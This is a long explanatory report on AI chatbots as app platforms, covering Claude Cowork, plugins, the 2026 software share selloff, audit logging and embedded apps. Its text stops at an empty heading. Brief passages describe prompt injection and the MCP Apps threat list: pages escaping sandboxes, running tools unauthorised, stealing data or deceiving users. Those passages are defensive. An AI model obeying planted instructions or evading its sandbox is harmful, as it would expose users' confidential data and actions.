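OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become an app store for AI, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026). Miller (2026), in *There's an AI app store waiting to happen*, compares the present with the first iPhone, which went on sale without an app store. Apple expected to write the useful software itself, but no single company could have written everything people turned out to want. Miller thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position, because they keep adding their own features to Claude and ChatGPT. Miller wrote this less than two weeks after DevDay, and so evidently didn't think OpenAI's directory solved the problem.

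Unlike a phone's app store, ChatGPT can suggest an app while a user is describing her problem, using details she has already given, such as her budget or deadline. On a phone, she has to know that she needs an app, search for it and install it. ChatGPT's suggestions could help small developers whose names users wouldn't think to search for. Developers also benefit because they can now build one interface for several chatbots, which was never possible to the same degree with iPhone and Android apps.

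AI agents may matter even more, because they can use an app without a person opening it. *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* (張, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 applications through plugins. If people give agents enough of their routine work, software makers will have to make their products available wherever those agents run, whether or not customers enjoy using apps in a chat.

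The best argument against the idea is about money. Apple's store gave developers a simple way to charge strangers. OpenAI announced no comparable billing or revenue sharing at DevDay 2026, although it had promised details on how developers could earn money a year earlier. It did announce two more limited arrangements:

- With "Sign in with ChatGPT", Plus and Pro subscribers can use their ChatGPT allowance in 16 partners' products. This saves them from paying for AI twice, and may save the partner the cost of supplying it.
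- In OpenAI Marketplace, eligible large customers can buy software from more than 30 partners with money they have already committed to spend with OpenAI. The partners include Adobe, Salesforce and ServiceNow, which hardly needed help to find large customers.

Neither arrangement gives a student who builds an app a way to charge two dollars for it. This lack of a payment system is a serious obstacle to a market for new apps, but only a minor one to using existing services such as Asana or Slack through a chatbot. Their customers already pay for a subscription, so the app in the chat only has to keep them satisfied.

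OpenAI's record is another reason for doubt. A developer who built a plugin in 2023 lost it within about a year, and one who built a GPT for a large company may now have to convert it. The shared standard reduces this risk, because a developer could still offer the same MCP server and interface in Claude or Visual Studio Code if OpenAI changed course again.

Developers may also compete with the platform's owner. At the same DevDay, OpenAI introduced its own documents, spreadsheets and slides, which Shipper says are meant to replace tools such as Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Notion is also a partner for signing in with ChatGPT. Apple has long competed with its own developers, and its store has still prospered, so this conflict doesn't rule out a successful platform. But it gives companies a reason to keep their best features in their own products.

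On phones, ChatGPT and Claude are apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Apple and Google control which software can run on the device and, for many digital purchases, how the user pays. A chatbot on a laptop faces fewer of these restrictions, which is one reason office software is an easier place to begin.

The newest apps raise a different doubt, about the role of the conversation. OpenAI now lets users open an app in full screen from the sidebar, and Anthropic added fuller views in November 2026. Someone who works in a full-screen editor opened from an icon is using software much as before, with an assistant beside it. Salomon and Yosef reported a related problem in the spring. Each time the model calls a tool, the host replaces the current interface with a new one, which disrupts work in a crowded dashboard or design program. They were working on a proposal called App Tools, which would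 let the model operate the interface that is already open.

So far, chat has worked better for reaching services that people already use than for finding new ones. Agents could change this fairly quickly, since an agent can use an app that people would find unpleasant in a small window. The number of people who return to an app after the first week and the amount developers earn from customers they first met in ChatGPT would be much better tests than the size of ChatGPT's audience.

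## Claude Cowork and Anthropic's push into business software in early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026, two weeks before the interactive apps. The apps let people work in Slack or Asana from a chat, but users still have to ask for each step, while Cowork takes on a whole task. By the end of February, Anthropic had added plugins for particular jobs and controls for large companies, and investors had sold off shares in many office software companies.

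### What Cowork does

A user gives Cowork a folder on her computer and describes the result she wants. Claude can then read, edit and create files in that folder. Anthropic's examples are sorting and renaming a folder of downloads, turning a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. Claude makes a plan, works through it and updates the user on its progress. She can add more tasks without waiting for the first to finish.

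For the expenses, Claude would open each screenshot, find the shop, date and amount, add a row to a spreadsheet and save the file in the folder. In an ordinary chat at the time, the user would have had to upload the screenshots and download the result.

Cowork shares its foundations with Claude Code, which customers had started using for work other than programming. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that he had already been describing Claude Code as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. An agent that can run commands can do almost anything on a computer, but most office workers don't know how to use one like that, and Cowork gave them a simpler way to start.

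Cowork runs Claude's code on the user's computer in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the rest of the system. The user chooses which folders and connectors Claude can see, but these limits don't protect the files inside those folders. Anthropic warned at launch that Claude can delete files if told to and may misunderstand an instruction, so it is safer to give Claude copies of important files. Anthropic also warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that Claude reads.

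### From preview to general release

At first, only subscribers to the Max plan could use Cowork, and only on a Mac. The plan cost $100 or $200 a month, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic extended the preview to the $20 Pro plan on 16 January, to Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January, and to Windows on 10 February. It added scheduled tasks on 25 February, so a user could have Claude prepare the same report every Monday.

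Cowork left preview on 9 April 2026, when Anthropic made it generally available to all paying customers through the desktop app. It began reaching the web and phones in July, according to Anthropic's release notes. Those versions run on Anthropic's servers, so a task can continue after the user closes her laptop. In August Cowork got its own browser. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* recommends using it for sites that have no connector. Since September, Anthropic has been merging Cowork with ordinary chat so that users don't have to choose between them.

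The interactive apps came to Cowork some time after their launch. Anthropic hasn't published the date, so it is unclear whether they arrived before or after the general release.

### Four releases in six weeks

| Date in 2026 | Release | What it added | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Cowork | Multi-step work on files in a folder | Max subscribers on a Mac |
| 26 January | Interactive apps | Views of outside services that users can edit in a chat | Paying customers, on the web and desktop |
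| 30 January | Cowork plugins | Ready-made instructions and connections for particular jobs | All paying customers |
| 24 February | Enterprise release | Private plugin marketplaces, administrator controls, more connectors and plugins | Mainly Team and Enterprise customers |

Besides skills and connectors, a Cowork plugin can contain slash commands, which start a prepared task, and sub-agents, which each handle part of the work. All of these are files, so a plugin is easy to copy and edit. Companies could adapt one by describing the changes in plain language, according to Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026).

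Anthropic published eleven plugins that its own staff had built and used. Ten covered areas such as sales, finance, marketing, customer support, law and biology research, and the eleventh helped people make more plugins. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* describes a sales plugin that connects Claude to a company's customer records, teaches it the company's sales process, and adds commands for researching prospects and following up on calls.

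The legal plugin, which soon became the best known, reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements. It gave subscribers instructions and connections for a model they already had, although Reuters described it as a new AI model on 4 February.

Plugins were at first stored on each user's computer, so large companies had no convenient way to give everyone the same version or withdraw a faulty one. The February release addressed this with private marketplaces, where administrators decide which plugins their staff can install (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic boosts Claude Cowork with new plugins, admin tools*). Administrators could also install a plugin for everyone automatically.

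Anthropic added plugins for human resources, design, engineering and operations, and several for finance, including investment banking and wealth management. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Beyond Chat Into Enterprise Workflows* described Claude's work across applications as one of the more concrete demonstrations. This feature, still a research preview, let Claude analyse figures in Excel and use that context to make a presentation in PowerPoint.

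Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted Claude to become a "full collaborator". The four releases fit that aim, but nothing shows that Anthropic planned them as one launch. Its developers may have finished them at about the same time.

### How the parts work together

Suppose Ines manages customer accounts and has to prepare for a contract renewal. She has a folder with two years of call notes, the old contract and a draft price list. Her company has added a `/renewal` command to the sales plugin, with instructions for writing the kind of brief its managers expect.

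1. Ines gives Cowork the folder and types the command. Claude reads the plugin's instructions and makes a plan.
2. One sub-agent goes through the call notes for complaints, while another uses the Clay connector to check whether the customer's management has changed.
3. Claude asks Amplitude how much the customer uses the product. A chart opens, and Ines changes its dates to cover the whole contract.
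4. Claude writes the brief and a short presentation and saves both in the folder.
5. Claude drafts a Slack message to the finance team about the discount. Ines corrects the figure in the message composer and sends it.

Cowork provides access to Ines's files and carries the task from one step to the next. The plugin supplies the company's procedure, and the connectors supply the outside data. Ines uses the embedded interfaces in the third and fifth steps to adjust or check something by hand. When the apps launched in January, she could have completed the same task in Cowork with ordinary connectors, but would have read the usage figures as text and approved the message without the composer.

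In the third step, Ines could run into the same problem Lena had with her region filter in Amplitude, so she should ask Claude to set the dates itself. A plugin can also spread an error. If `/renewal` leaves out customers' unpaid bills, every account manager in the company will get a brief without them.

Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* gives similar examples from customers. Airtree, an investment firm, prepares for board meetings with a workflow that draws on a company's files, its Slack updates and news about its competitors, then compares the result with notes from the previous meeting. Zapier, which makes automation software, connected Cowork to Slack, a staff database and the project tracker Jira to find out what was delaying its engineers. The article presents both as successes but does not report how often Claude made mistakes or how long people spent checking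 its work.

### The fall in software shares

On Tuesday 3 February 2026, four days after Anthropic released the plugins, investors sold shares in companies that provide software, data and professional services. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) gives these falls for the day:

| Company | Business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
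| Thomson Reuters | Legal databases and news | Nearly 18% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax information | About 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | 2.9% |

The figure for Thomson Reuters comes from before the market closed. Goodman later put its loss at about 15 per cent in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. The nickname "SaaSpocalypse" combines "apocalypse" with SaaS, or software as a service, which customers pay for by subscription.

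The wider market fell much less, with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, losing 0.84 per cent. A Goldman Sachs basket of American software shares lost 6 per cent on its worst day since the previous April, according to Easton, Ren and Reinicke's *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*. On Wednesday the selling reached Asia, and RELX and Wolters Kluwer dropped about another 3 per cent, according to Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026).

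### Did the plugins cause it?

Much of the press attributed the losses to Anthropic. In *Claude AI May Make Analyst Groupthink Even Worse*, Olson (2026) put the total at $1 trillion and wrote that Anthropic's tools had triggered it, but added, "At least, that's what the herd decided." News reports were often more careful than their headlines. Indyk and Masoni's same-day Reuters report called the legal plugin "one catalyst".

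The dates and prices are certain, and traders and analysts named the plugin when reporters asked them, but it is much harder to establish how much of the losses the plugin caused. The best evidence for its role is that the four companies with the largest losses in the table above all had legal businesses, and Anthropic had just released a legal tool. A general loss of confidence in software does not obviously explain why RELX fell nearly five times as much as Microsoft.

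But software shares had begun falling before Anthropic released the plugins. A fund that tracks American software shares fell 4.6 per cent on 3 February, its sixth daily loss in a row, so the run began on 27 January, three days before the release. The same fund had lost 15 per cent in January, its worst month since 2008. The six-day run also began the day after the interactive apps launched, but none of these reports attributes the losses to the apps.

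Several companies also had their own problems. Shares in SAP, the German business software company, had fallen more than 16 per cent the week before, after its cloud revenue forecast disappointed investors. The advertising group Publicis fell on 3 February after publishing its results. Thomson Reuters had already lost almost half its value in a year, and National Bank of Canada had cut its target price for the shares from C$300 to C$190 that week, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. Only 71 per cent of S&P 500 software companies that had reported results had beaten revenue expectations, compared with 85 per cent for technology as a whole.

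Cowork itself may have contributed to the fall in software shares before any plugin existed. The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* linked the January losses to Cowork's release and to enthusiastic posts from its users. So the plugin probably explains a good part of the extra losses at legal publishers on 3 February, but little of the decline in software shares over the whole winter.

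Analysts disagreed about whether the fear made sense. Toni Kaplan's team at Morgan Stanley saw the legal plugin as a sign of stronger competition and "thus a potential negative" for Thomson Reuters. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments, said the market sometimes "shoots first and asks questions later". Olson thought the plugin was less effective than products from Harvey and Legora, two legal AI companies that had been selling such tools for some time. Olson also suspected that investors had used it as an excuse to leave positions they were already nervous about.

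The best-known reply came from Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools* reported that he called the idea of AI replacing software tools "the most illogical thing in the world" and argued that AI would use existing software instead of rebuilding it. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it gains little from alarm about AI, but the interactive apps are decent evidence for his view. When Claude opens an Asana board, the customer still needs an Asana account.

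Jonathan McMullan of the investment company Schroders raised a problem that remains even if Huang is right. Many software companies charge for each user. If AI lets a business do the same work with 80 employees instead of 100, it may buy a fifth fewer Asana subscriptions, whether or not Claude ever competes with Asana.

Thomson Reuters was both a customer and a competitor of Anthropic. Its chief executive, Steve Hasker, appeared in Anthropic's broadcast for the February release and described Claude as a key model for the company, which also uses models from other suppliers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions* noted that Anthropic competes with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's AI assistant for lawyers.

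Shares in several software and data companies jumped on the day of that release. Anthropic had named many of them as partners, including LegalZoom and FactSet, whose shares had fallen sharply three weeks earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic's 'Cowork' Update Ignites Enterprise Software Stock Rally* (2026) attributed the gains to the announcement. That explanation deserves the same caution as the one for the fall, though it is plausible that investors felt better about companies Anthropic was working with.

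Most use of Cowork came from outside engineering, according to Anthropic's own account, published in April. Teams in law, finance and marketing gave Claude the tasks around their core work, such as project updates, presentations and short research projects, rather than the core work itself. That doesn't fit the worst fears of February, since lawyers who use Claude this way still need a legal database, at least for now.

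### Anthropic's revenue and customers

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Its revenue run rate was $14 billion a year. A run rate usually projects revenue from a recent short period over a whole year, so this one implies sales of nearly $1.2 billion a month.

In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and reported a run rate above $47 billion, more than three times the February figure. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) includes both sets of figures. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, and by October Reuters reported that a valuation above $2 trillion was possible.

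Actual revenue for 2025 was far below the run rate, at nearly $4.6 billion, and operating losses were more than $8 billion. Revenue and run rate differ this much because a fast-growing company earns much more at the end of a year than at the beginning. But the run rate will hold only if customers keep paying at the current pace, and many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contract.

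Peterson adds that run rates aren't audited and that AI companies may differ in how they count sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, one AI company might report $100 and another $80.

More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, and eight of the ten largest American companies by revenue were clients, according to company figures collected in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). The paper also puts Claude Code's run rate at $2.5 billion in February, a little under a fifth of Anthropic's total.

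These figures show that businesses were spending heavily on Claude by the time the apps appeared. They don't show how much the apps contributed, because Anthropic doesn't charge separately for them. A $20-a-month Pro subscription looks the same in the accounts whether the customer wanted Asana in her chat or a better model.

The growth between February and May doesn't settle the question either. In those months, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, made Cowork generally available, and let organisations buy Enterprise plans without talking to a salesperson. Any of these could have mattered more than the apps. It would be much more useful to know how many customers open an interactive app each week, and how their renewal rate compares with that of similar customers who don't, but Anthropic hasn't published either figure.

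The valuation is even weaker evidence about the apps, since it depends on profits many years away. Peterson calculated that to justify $965 billion, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $1.47 trillion in ten years under fairly strict financial assumptions, or $386 billion under generous ones.

### What companies could record

Businesses in regulated industries often have to show who did what. If a bank employee had used Cowork to correct client records in January 2026, and an examiner later asked who approved the changes, the bank might have had no central record to show. Anthropic warned in its help pages that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports, or the Compliance API, which lets a company's own systems retrieve what employees do in Claude.

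In late March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* still warned organisations that need audit trails not to enable Cowork "for regulated workloads". Conversation histories stayed on employees' computers, where administrators couldn't manage or export them. An owner could switch Cowork on or off only for the whole organisation.

Companies had a partial substitute in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records of a program's activity to monitoring software. They could use it to track usage, costs and the tools Claude had called, but Anthropic said it didn't replace audit logging.

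The April release let Enterprise administrators give Cowork to some teams and not others, and set a spending limit for each group. It also added to the OpenTelemetry records whether a person had approved an action or Claude had gone ahead automatically. Anthropic later extended the Compliance API to Cowork in beta, which it said "closes a gap" (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, undated).

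| Limit in early 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compliance API didn't cover Cowork | Enterprise customers can retrieve Cowork sessions |
| Histories stayed on employees' computers | Local copies remain, and administrators can't delete them centrally, but Enterprise administrators can retrieve the content |
| One switch for the whole organisation | Enterprise customers can choose by group |
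| Anthropic advised against regulated work | The general warning has gone from the help page, but some restrictions remain |
| Audit logs and data exports didn't cover Cowork | The help page no longer mentions this gap, but doesn't confirm that Anthropic has closed it |

Enterprise customers therefore no longer face the most serious limit. Team customers can use OpenTelemetry but not the new transcripts, so a small firm that needs a full audit trail is in much the same position as before. Current versions of the desktop program also omit the text of prompts and replies from OpenTelemetry records unless the company changes a setting.

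HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires healthcare organisations to have a special agreement with any supplier that handles patient records. Anthropic's agreement can cover Cowork in the desktop program, but only if the customer applies a particular configuration, which also prevents Cowork from running in the cloud, according to Anthropic's current help page. Transcripts of these sessions last for at most 30 days, compared with a default of six years for other Enterprise customers' desktop sessions, so a hospital that needs them for longer has to save its own copies.

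The transcripts are also incomplete. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that they include the user's requests, Claude's replies, and the text that passes between Claude and its tools. They leave out Claude's reasoning and replace images and PDFs with a short note. For Cowork sessions on an employee's computer, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its model, so the transcript omits anything else that happens on the device.

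When an employee ticks off a task on an interactive Asana board inside Claude, the click may never reach the model, so the transcript would presumably miss it. The same change would appear in the transcript if the employee had typed the request. An investigator who wants to know who closed the task should also check Asana's own records.

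## Whole applications inside Claude: the November 2026 release

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic began letting other companies open their full applications inside Claude. The January apps showed pages that developers had designed for a chat, such as a task board or a message draft. After the upgrade, users could open the complete editor of Confluence, Atlassian's service for shared documents, beside a conversation and edit a page themselves or have Claude edit it. As in January, Anthropic promised work "without switching tabs". OpenAI had announced similar apps six weeks earlier, which open from ChatGPT's sidebar and fill the window.

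### Partners, plans and platforms

Anthropic gave the details in a separate post, which Cornelißen summarised two days later. The post named eight partners: Asana, Canva, Carta (share ownership management), Dropbox, monday.com, Smartsheet (spreadsheets for project work), Vercel (web hosting) and Webflow (website design). It also gave examples from Atlassian, Box, Notion, HubSpot (sales and marketing) and Adobe, whose app can retouch images and black out passages in PDFs.

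Of the nine January services, only Asana, Box, Canva and monday.com are among these thirteen. Figma, Shopify and the legal AI company Harvey were still working on their integrations. Cornelißen doesn't list Slack, Amplitude, Clay or Hex as partners or examples, so their users presumably kept the views they already had.

The upgrade covers every plan, including the free one, and Anthropic turns it on by default for anyone who has enabled the connector. It is a public preview, so details may change. Users need Claude on the web or desktop and an account with the new interface, which merges chat and Cowork. Anthropic began rolling out that interface to Pro and Max subscribers, according to its *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, so some free users may have had to wait. Phones still show only the older views.

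### Cards, panels and full screens

Claude can now show an app in a side panel as well as in the compact cards and full-screen views it had in January. The panel stays open next to the chat, so the user can keep typing and watch the app change.

Some connectors can open the tool's own site as well as pages designed for a chat. Each developer decides which of these to support, so Asana and Dropbox may look quite different inside Claude.

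Users can now open a supported app from Claude's navigation without asking Claude for it first, and they can pin it to the sidebar. Anthropic notes that each browser stores its own pins, so an app pinned on the web doesn't appear in the desktop program. Someone could open Asana this way and work in it without prompting Claude at all, which makes Claude more like a browser with an assistant attached.

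### Editing a Confluence page

Confluence and Notion open in their full editors. Suppose Nadia maintains her company's travel policy, a long Confluence page with a table of allowances, and has already connected Atlassian's service to Claude.

1. She opens Confluence from Claude's navigation. The editor appears with her own account signed in, so she sees the pages she normally can.
2. She finds the travel policy and keeps it open beside the chat.
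3. She types, "Raise the daily meal allowance from £30 to £35 wherever it appears, and add a short section on train travel."
4. Claude asks for her approval, unless she has set that action to "Always allow". The changes then appear in Confluence as Claude makes them.
5. She notices that Claude has also changed a £30 limit on taxi fares. She corrects it by hand and widens a column in the table.

Atlassian wasn't among the January partners, but a January-style Confluence app would have worked roughly as follows.

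| | A January-style app | Confluence in November |
|---|---|---|
| What opens | A page designed for the chat | The full editor |
| How Nadia opens it | She asks for something that calls for it | She asks, or opens it herself |
| What she can change by hand | Whatever the developer built controls for | Whatever she can change in Confluence |
| What Claude can change | Whatever the developer provides tools for | The same |
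| Where she can use it | Web, desktop and, since March, phones | Web and desktop |

The last step shows the main advantage over the January form, in which Nadia could have widened the column only if Atlassian had included a control for it. Otherwise she would have had to open Confluence in another tab.

The upgrade adds more to what Nadia can do than to what Claude can do, and Claude still can't do everything the editor can. Makhana Mornings' *An app inside AI chat is not the same as an agent* (2026) warns that a familiar app on the screen doesn't mean Claude supports every feature. If Atlassian offers no tool for restricting who can read a page, Nadia can change that setting in the editor, but Claude can't. With monday.com's earlier panels, by contrast, the model could change far more than the panels displayed.

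Nadia may also have a problem like Lena's with the Amplitude filter. Suppose she raises the meal allowance again by hand, to £40, and then asks Claude to announce the new policy in Slack. Anthropic hasn't explained whether Claude sees edits that a user makes in an embedded site. If Claude relies on its own earlier change, it will announce £35. She should ask Claude to reread the page before it writes the announcement.

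### Why embedded sites need a Verified listing

Each listing in Anthropic's directory has either a Verified or a Community label. According to Cornelißen, only developers with a Verified listing can embed a site or add an entry to Claude's navigation.

Anthropic's reason is probably that embedded sites are harder to inspect. The host receives a January-style app's page in advance and can check the code before running it. A company can change its live website at any time, and Anthropic couldn't review every page a user might reach. The first version of MCP Apps excluded links to outside pages partly for this reason. With embedded sites, Anthropic has to rely more on knowing who runs the service.

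Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit". The label also gives verified developers a commercial advantage. A student with a Community listing can still offer cards in the conversation, but can't get an icon in the sidebar beside Notion's.

### Skills, Tasks and Elicitation

Two weeks later, on 24 November, Anthropic added features that affect how Claude works with a connected app. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) compares the result to working with another agent.

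**Skills over MCP** lets a server supply written instructions along with its tools. Claude can learn from a tool's description that it can create a Confluence page, for example, but not how a particular company lays out its project reports. The server can now supply those instructions, and Claude loads them only when a task calls for them. These skills update with the server. Developers could already distribute skills in plugins, but users had to install those separately and could end up with an old version.

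Shopify uses the feature to help Claude design and update a merchant's online shop, and HubSpot uses it to set up new customers. The feature is in public beta and is on by default for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers. Team administrators have to enable it, and Enterprise customers don't have it yet.

**Tasks**, now generally available, gives developers a standard way to accept a long job and return the result later. In May, Anthropic told developers that a tool call in Claude's web and desktop versions would time out after five minutes. Hex's agent can need several minutes to answer one question, so Claude has to keep checking on its progress.

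**Elicitation**, also generally available, lets a server request information from the user partway through a job. If Asana adopted it, its server could prompt Dana to say which Sam she meant, so she wouldn't have to spot the wrong one in a preview.

File uploads were due soon afterwards. Carta plans to combine them with a skill so that Claude can draft and issue shares from an uploaded document. A mistake in issuing shares would be much harder to undo than a misplaced task.

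### Listed, interactive and used

Anthropic's catalogue of connectors and plugins is now called Claude Marketplace. In November, Anthropic said the catalogue had more than 9,000 entries. That figure and the number of apps in the January launch count different things, so the thousandfold difference between them is misleading.

| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 9 | Interactive apps at launch |
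| 19 June | 139 | Connectors in the productivity category alone |
| 28 July | More than 950 | MCP servers in Anthropic's directory |
| 10 November | More than 9,000 | Connectors and plugins, including community-built ones |

The June figure comes from DirJournal's *The Claude Connectors List, Organized by People Who Build Directories* (2026), an independent inventory. The catalogue was already growing before November. In April, for example, Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (2026) introduced connectors for software that designers and other creative professionals use.

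The November total of 9,000 includes plugins, which the earlier total of 950 did not. Some plugins may contain only written instructions and connect to nothing. One company can also have several entries, as Salesforce does with a plugin and a separate connector. The increase therefore doesn't show that the number of connected services grew almost tenfold in fifteen weeks.

Far fewer entries are interactive. Anthropic's January and November announcements list 18 services with an interface in Claude, or 0.2 per cent of 9,000 entries. Anthropic's help page lists eight, all from the January launch. The true number is surely higher than 18, since developers can add interfaces without an announcement, but even 180 would be only 2 per cent. The number that can open a full site must be smaller still.

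Anthropic hasn't published how many people use these apps in total, though it evidently has the data. According to its *Claude.ai Documentation*, it ranks the directory by usage and shows developers usage figures for their own listings. If use follows the pattern of phone apps, a few dozen well-known services probably account for most of it, and thousands of entries have almost no users.

Ranking connectors by usage tends to keep popular ones at the top, where more people find them. Anthropic partly offsets this with Suggested Connectors, in which Claude recommends a connector during a conversation. Every service in the directory is eligible, but connectors that users add by entering an address are not. A little-known scheduling tool could therefore reach someone who would never have scrolled down to it, if Claude recommends it over a famous competitor.

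### Anthropic's own spreadsheets, whiteboards and designs

On the day Anthropic opened Claude to more outside apps, it also released new types of artifact that compete with some of those apps. Artifact is Anthropic's name for something Claude builds that the user can keep and edit, such as a document or a small program.

- **Claude Sheets** makes spreadsheets with formulas, several tabs and drop-down lists, often from one request. Claude highlights the cells it changes, as Vonk (2026), in *Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data*, points out.
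- **Claude Whiteboards** gives a team a shared canvas. People can talk, type or sketch, and Claude arranges their ideas into diagrams, groups or a timeline with owners and dates.
- **Claude Data**, formerly Claude Dashboards, connects to sources such as Snowflake, a data storage service, and turns the data into dashboards, illustrated reports or short narrated videos.

Sheets and Whiteboards are in beta on all paid plans. Claude Data is generally available, but one of its most useful features is still in beta. That feature lets a company's data team certify definitions for Claude to use, so that "active customer" means the same thing on every dashboard.

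Claude could already make documents, slide decks and designs, and Anthropic promotes Design as a separate product. Anthropic had not yet released Claude Meetings. The French trade site Le Monde Informatique lists meeting notes among the functions Anthropic had added (*Anthropic enrichit Claude avec de nouveaux outils collaboratifs*, 2026), but Anthropic described them only as "coming soon".

Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic takes on Google and Microsoft with Claude Sheets*, treated the spreadsheet as a challenge to the two largest makers of office software. Neither company was among the partners named for the embedded apps. Anthropic reaches their customers through extensions that bring Claude into Google Workspace and Microsoft 365.

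Claude carries the same context from one of Anthropic's own tools to the next, an advantage that no partner can easily match. A team can turn a whiteboard plan into a spreadsheet and then a dashboard without explaining it again. Maya, by comparison, had to export her flow chart from FigJam as an image before she could put it in a Canva deck. The drawback is that the team's work then depends on Claude, although Dynamic Business' *Claude Sheets, Whiteboards and Data for collaboration* reports that users can export a whiteboard as an image or send it to Miro or Lucid, two established whiteboard services.

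On 24 November, Anthropic also began rolling out a beta feature that lets people install artifacts on a Mac or Windows computer and open them like any other program (Anthropic, *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps*, 2026). For example, someone who made a sales tracker in Claude can now open it from her desktop, alongside the sales software she pays for.

### What the app makers gain and what they risk

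Smartsheet is in the most awkward position, because Anthropic named it as a partner on 10 November and released its own spreadsheet the same day. Several other companies face a similar overlap.

| What Anthropic offers | Companies with apps in Claude that sell something similar |
|---|---|
| Sheets | Smartsheet |
| Whiteboards | Figma, with FigJam |
| Data | Amplitude, Hex |
| Designs and slide decks | Canva, Figma, Adobe |
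| Documents | Notion, Atlassian |
| Custom project boards and account trackers | Asana, monday.com, HubSpot |

The last row comes from Anthropic's suggestions for artifacts that teams could ask Claude to build. The suggestions also include a table for reviewing contracts, which is close to Harvey's business.

A company that joins can reach Claude's users when they need its product, and its customers still pay for their subscriptions. The November form also has an advantage over the January one for the company, because customers can open its full site, where it can see how they work and show them new features, much as it would in a browser. When Claude carries out a typed request instead, the company receives little more than a tool call.

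The risk for Smartsheet is that customers start to see Claude as the place where they work and Smartsheet as one of several places to store a table. A customer could ask Claude to copy her table into Sheets, and a month later she could cancel her Smartsheet subscription. Investors had similar fears when they sold software shares in February.

Staying out wouldn't remove Claude Sheets, though, so each company has to decide whether joining would make its customers more likely to leave. It would probably make those who already spend most of the day in Claude less likely to, because a product they can open there is easier to keep using. The risk is greater with customers who now go straight to the company's own site, since they could get into the habit of opening the product in Claude instead. A company should join if most of its customers already work in Claude, but it has more reason to hold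 something back if most of them come to its own site, unless its competitors are already in the sidebar.

So far, the companies' actions suggest that most would rather take part, though on different terms.

Asana has gone furthest. It was a partner in both January and November, and it also uses Claude inside its own product. In Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026), Asana's product chief, Arnab Bose, describes AI agents that run on Claude and act as teammates, with limited roles, a shared memory and work that everyone can see. Asana seems to be betting that companies will need one record of what each person and agent is doing. That record is harder to replace than a task board. Anthropic published the article, so it was unlikely to include much about Asana's worries.

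**Canva** also joined both launches, although Claude can make designs and slides without it. Its connector offers features that a general design tool lacks, such as a company's saved Brand Kit and an editor its staff already know. Canva has spread its risk by working with ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot too.

**Figma** has been more selective. Its January app did not involve its main design editor, and the feature it released with Anthropic in February moves screens from Claude Code into that editor. Figma's absence from the November launch could reflect caution about the editor, but a full design program may simply take longer to embed.

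**Adobe** put an app in Claude and, on the same day, previewed a different approach in which outside AI agents would connect to its software on the user's computer. Makhana Mornings considers the two quite separate, because retouching a picture in a chat doesn't give a creative team the layered project file a colleague needs to continue the work. If the previewed approach succeeds, Claude could help with serious projects while the files and the editing stay in Adobe's programs.

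Smaller companies have less choice about staying in Claude. Whimsical, which sells whiteboards, offers a Claude connector that creates flow charts, mind maps, wireframes and project plans on its boards. Customers can now get some of this from Claude Whiteboards as part of a subscription they already pay for, but leaving Claude would only make Whimsical harder to find.

When a customer doesn't name a product, Claude's choice matters a lot. If a connected service has a view that fits, Claude uses it before drawing its own chart or diagram, but Anthropic's help page doesn't extend that rule to Sheets or Whiteboards. If a Smartsheet customer asks for "a table of the launch tasks", Claude could open Smartsheet or make its own sheet, and the customer may not care which.

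## What a harmful app could do, and what stops it

An app in Claude is another company's code running beside a conversation that may contain confidential work. The MCP Apps specification, by Salomon and colleagues, lists five dangers. A server could send a harmful page, and a page could try to escape from its sandbox, run tools without the user's authorisation, steal data or deceive the user. Someone other than the app's maker could also attack, by taking over an honest company's page or planting text in a document that the app displays.

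The specification uses MUST for rules that every host has to follow, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. Several of the defences are only recommended or optional, which makes them weaker than they first appear.

### Harmful pages

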